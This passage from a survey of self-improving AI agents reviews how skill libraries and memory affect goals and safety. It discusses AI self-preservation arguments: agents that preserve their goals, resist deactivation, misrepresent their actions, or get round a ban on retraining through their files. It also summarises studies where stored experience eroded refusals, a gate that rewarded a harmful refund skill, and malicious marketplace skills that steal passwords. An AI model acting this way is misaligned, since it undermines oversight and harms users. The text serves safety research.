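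### Where each channel has won

Adding to an agent's context has worked best when the agent lacked information about its surroundings and later tasks resembled earlier ones. In those cases, it could learn how an app or code base worked from a few transcripts. Training the weights has worked best when the model had the information but still behaved badly, as with the attacked rules and the rambling mathematics answers, or when the signal was spread thinly over many examples, as in the annual reports. Combining the two has usually scored highest, but often by a small margin, and sometimes only after careful work to coordinate them.

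These patterns come from small models, as the model doing the tasks had nine billion parameters or fewer in every direct comparison of the two channels here. Small models take little compute to train and are relatively poor at using long instructions, which probably makes updating the weights look better than it would on a frontier model.

Nobody has yet compared a self-written skill library, raw transcripts and training on the same stream of experience, alone and in combination. The stream would need to be long enough that the transcripts no longer fit in the model's context, and the test should end by giving the stored material to a new model. It would also need a single rule for counting the resources each method uses, which *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, says is required for equal-budget claims. The review also distinguishes comparing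 finished libraries from comparing ways of building them. This matters because a finished library may easily outperform the alternatives and still not be worth building for only twenty tasks.

Skill-V's model scored 14.8% on ALFWorld with neither training nor a skill library, 78.6% with training alone, and 95.3% with both. Testing the untrained model with the finished library would take little work and would give part of the answer. A score below about 31.5% would mean that training and the library made each other more useful, while a higher score would mean that their gains overlapped.

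## Whether gains kept in files leave goals and safety checks intact

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their goals from modification. A system built to win at chess would win fewer chess games if it were changed to prefer checkers, so the change would be a mistake by its current standards. Retraining risks changing an agent's goals because it alters the weights. An agent that improves by writing tools would seem to avoid this risk.

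### The argument in steps

1. An agent judges any change to itself by the goals it has now.
2. Retraining might alter those goals, and the agent can't reliably check in advance whether it will.
3. Writing files leaves the weights as they were.
4. The agent's goals therefore stay the same, and it can delete any file that turns out badly.
5. So the agent has a reason to prefer files to retraining, and it can keep improving before anyone knows how to hold goals fixed during training.

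Suppose retraining would make an agent k times as effective, but with probability p would also replace its goals with ones that are worthless by its present standards. Retraining is worthwhile only if (1 − p)k is greater than 1. If p is 20%, the agent must become at least 25% more effective to break even. A tool that carries no such risk is worth writing whenever the gain justifies the effort.

The premise that agents judge changes by their present goals holds only for some designs. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists three unusual cases in which a system would choose to change its goals. In one, a system makes itself value revenge so that others will believe its threats. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a more general 2016 result by Everitt and colleagues. They proved that self-modification is harmless for an agent that evaluates the future by its current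 goals. They also showed that it is dangerous for an agent that evaluates the future only by how satisfied its future self will be, because that agent could adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy.

It is also unclear how well the premise describes today's agents. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which agents resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. The experiments were deliberately adversarial, and Chin attributes the behaviour to agents pursuing a goal with tools and some awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. None of these experiments shows an agent choosing to keep its gains in files to avoid retraining. In the experiments on skill libraries, people decided to keep the weights fixed.

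The legal scholar Peter Salib makes the best case that retraining endangers an agent's goals, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips but that came to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. If it trains a better successor on the same rewards, the successor may discover casting and come to value that instead. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to pause self-improvement until they had solved this problem.

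Salib considers some ways an AI could get around the pause he predicts. It could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy wants to do the task itself, the copies become rivals. It could also build faster hardware, though thinking much faster might change its priorities. Self-written tools look safer than either, and if they can add a lot of ability, an AI would pause less than Salib predicts. A forum post, *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, describes an AI that has decided to preserve its goals but doesn't yet know how to do so while improving itself. Such an AI could keep adding skills and tools to its files in the meantime.

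In 2008, Omohundro suggested that a system with a built-in aversion to changing its source code might add "an interpreted layer on top of its basic layer" and change only that. His point was that barriers to self-improvement are hard to maintain. A skill library is a layer of this kind, so a rule that forbids an agent to retrain itself would still let it change itself through its skill library.

### Why fixed weights don't fix behaviour

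Unchanged weights are weak evidence that an agent's goals are unchanged. Loading a skill f changes the agent's policy from π_θ(action | x) to π_θ(action | x, f), even though the weights θ stay the same. Deleting f restores the old policy exactly, but the agent can behave very differently while f is in its context.

Many agents also receive their goals as text. For example, a company's instruction to help customers within its policy sits in the context alongside any skills the harness has loaded, so a skill can contradict it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) therefore counts changes to an agent's memory, and to its rule for accepting edits, as self-modification, even if its weights stay the same.

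Suppose an online shop's agent handles 100 complaints a day, 30 of which qualify for a refund. Each week the harness drafts a new version of the complaints skill and keeps it if customers' average rating goes up. One draft tells the agent to offer everyone a full refund immediately. The average rises from 3.9 stars to 4.7, so the draft goes into the library. If a refund costs $40, the shop now loses an extra $2,800 a day. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

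The gate compares only ratings, so the shop's losses don't count against the new skill. With an empty library, the same model would probably explain, if asked, why refunding everyone is a bad idea. As a safeguard, the harness could have the model review each proposed skill with no other skills loaded, so that earlier bad ones can't affect its judgment. An agent that wanted to protect its own goals would have the same reason to want this review.

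### What accumulated memory did to agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw almost the same thing in a simulation. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with users for 100 rounds and stored what happened. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

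The researchers also wrote histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. No model gave an unsafe answer without the histories, but an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe with them. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Since the histories were designed to encourage a bad shortcut, 71.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The lack of unsafe answers without the histories does support the claim that removing the memory restores the old behaviour.

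A less artificial test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarizing useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

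Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained themselves on their own data, and all had become less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. These results are a good reason to distrust retraining as a way to preserve an agent's goals, but storing gains in files can cause a similar decline in safety.

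### Harmless tasks and harmful requests

Fixing bugs could make an agent more willing to write harmful code. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting agents store lessons from harmless tasks only. To check whether longer prompts explained the effect, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks each agent completed.

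| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The rise in unsafe behaviour evidently came from the content of the lessons. Records of successful tasks show an agent how to get things done and almost never show it declining a request. Retrieving more of these records raised the rate further. Storing refusals as well largely prevented the rise, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

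Part of this decline comes from a gain in ability. In household tests, some agents had previously failed to carry out harmful instructions only because they got the output format wrong. Better formatting was the main cause in 18% to 39% of the cases that went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model. An agent that gets better at everything will complete more harmful tasks unless it also gets better at refusing them.

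### When a bad procedure becomes a skill

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested skill libraries directly. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private settings files to an outside server, and to save it as the team's standard. In a later session, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project. The request is harmless, but the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files.

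The researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks, alternating groups of harmful and harmless requests. They wiped everything except the skill library after each task and finished with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and various skill-writing methods, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. With EvoSkill, the agents did harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks. With SkillOpt, they did no harm in those tasks, although unsafe skills had been written there too.

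When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding about harmless experience, because they tested agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues' new sessions contained only harmless ones. Experience of ordinary work seems to make agents more likely to comply with a harmful request, but it seldom makes them do harm unprompted.

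Mao and colleagues then added checks that run when the agent OpenClaw writes a skill and when it reuses one. Averaged over two methods, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of useful work completed fell too, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version of the checks reduced harm to 5.3% and kept useful work at 52.0%.

More surprisingly, a version that used the same machinery but judged skills only by usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised useful work to 72.0%. So most of the reduction didn't depend on checking for danger. The difference between 8.0% and 4.0% is only six tasks out of 150. A gate that rewards usefulness can keep a harmful shortcut, as in the refund example, but it can also remove harmful steps that don't help with the task.

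Stored lessons can make agents safer too. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) had an agent learn from 60 household tasks and tested it on 90 others. The first safety rules raised the share of tasks completed safely from 17.8% to 20.0% but lowered overall success because the agent acted too early, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full. Its results improved steadily as it learned from verified successes and failures. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), a gated library grew from 26 skills to 47, and the newer skills improved refusals of harmful requests without making the agent less useful. That system also trained the model, so the gains can't be attributed to the library alone.

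### Flawed tools and skills from strangers

An agent's own tools can be unsafe without anyone intending harm. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second task was similar but needed more care. For example, the archive might have been built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The tool was flawed in about half of these cases, and in the others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A model might write the same flawed code again each time, so these figures don't show how much harm comes from saving it.

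Many agents can install strangers' skills from public marketplaces, which adds the risk of deliberate attack. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one large marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), most known cases are familiar software attacks in a new form. The difference is that a skill runs while the agent is working for the user, so theft can look like a normal part of the task.

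Few available skills are confirmed attacks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and the marketplaces removed all of them once they knew. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 with hidden malicious content among 134,934. Carelessly written skills are far more common. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. Automatic scanners aren't much help in telling malicious skills from careless ones, since *Context Matters* (2026) reports that they flagged from 6% to 46.8% of skills, depending on the marketplace.

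Agents are poor at screening outside code for themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Even when instructed to look for safety problems first, it refused only 69.0% of the time.

### Abilities gained after the safety tests

Companies test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but the agent may gain more through its files afterwards. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C does as well with some improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′. The compute-equivalent gain is

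C′/C.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and required no training, though it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Other improvements required some training, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, and each gain applied only to certain tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model five times as capable in general.

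Newer studies usually report success rates instead, as SkillsBench did for expert-written skills. Mao and colleagues reported how often agents completed harmful tasks, which is closer to what a safety test measures. Their agent Hermes completed 43.6% of the harmful tasks without a library and 83.6% while EvoSkill was building one. Harmful completions rose in 17 of the 21 combinations they tested.

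Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. If a company treats 60% on some test as dangerous, and files could raise the score by as much as g points before the next test, protection should begin at 60 − g. Choosing g is difficult because a buffer of 40 points would cover the Hermes result but would also restrict many models whose users never build such a library.

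Developers' own frameworks partly address this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that its models now improve "sometimes without major new training runs", and describes automated tests that can keep up with these improvements. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold, which works as a kind of buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets rules for the timing and outside review of Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks like these served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and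 for the EU AI Act.

More frequent testing works well for changes that the developer makes. It is much harder to do for a library that grows on a customer's computer, because the developer may never see the files. The customer can see them but may not have the tests, or any reason to run them. Tests run before release also can't catch a sudden change that happens later, like the one at round 60.

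### What people can check in a file

Files are easier to inspect than weights, which helps with safety as well as debugging. Mao and colleagues saved every version of each library and kept the model fixed, so they could trace harm in a new session to the skill that caused it and see which update had introduced it. They could also run the same task with an empty library to confirm that the agent was otherwise safe.

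Undoing changes to a skill library is also easy. *MemSkill* (2026) saves a copy of its library after every round of changes and returns to the best one if performance drops. A developer could also restore an earlier copy when safety drops, but only by measuring safety separately. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states this as the rule "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence." Deleting a skill doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it, or remove the skill from a model that has since learned it through training.

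Reading the files can fail to reveal safety problems. Mao and colleagues had a model rate how legitimate the unsafe skills would look to a reviewer, from 1 to 5, and those written by AutoSkill, a popular method, averaged about 4. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied, because each was a harmless record of ordinary work. The problem appeared only when an agent with those lessons in its context received a harmful request.

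Developers therefore need to test the agent with its library loaded as well as read the files. If a library causes harm in 4% of tasks, the chance of seeing that harm at least once in n independent test tasks is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, so a 95% chance takes about 74 tasks. Running that many is practical after a major update, but probably not after every new skill. Between full tests, a developer could limit what new skills can do, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends files or money.
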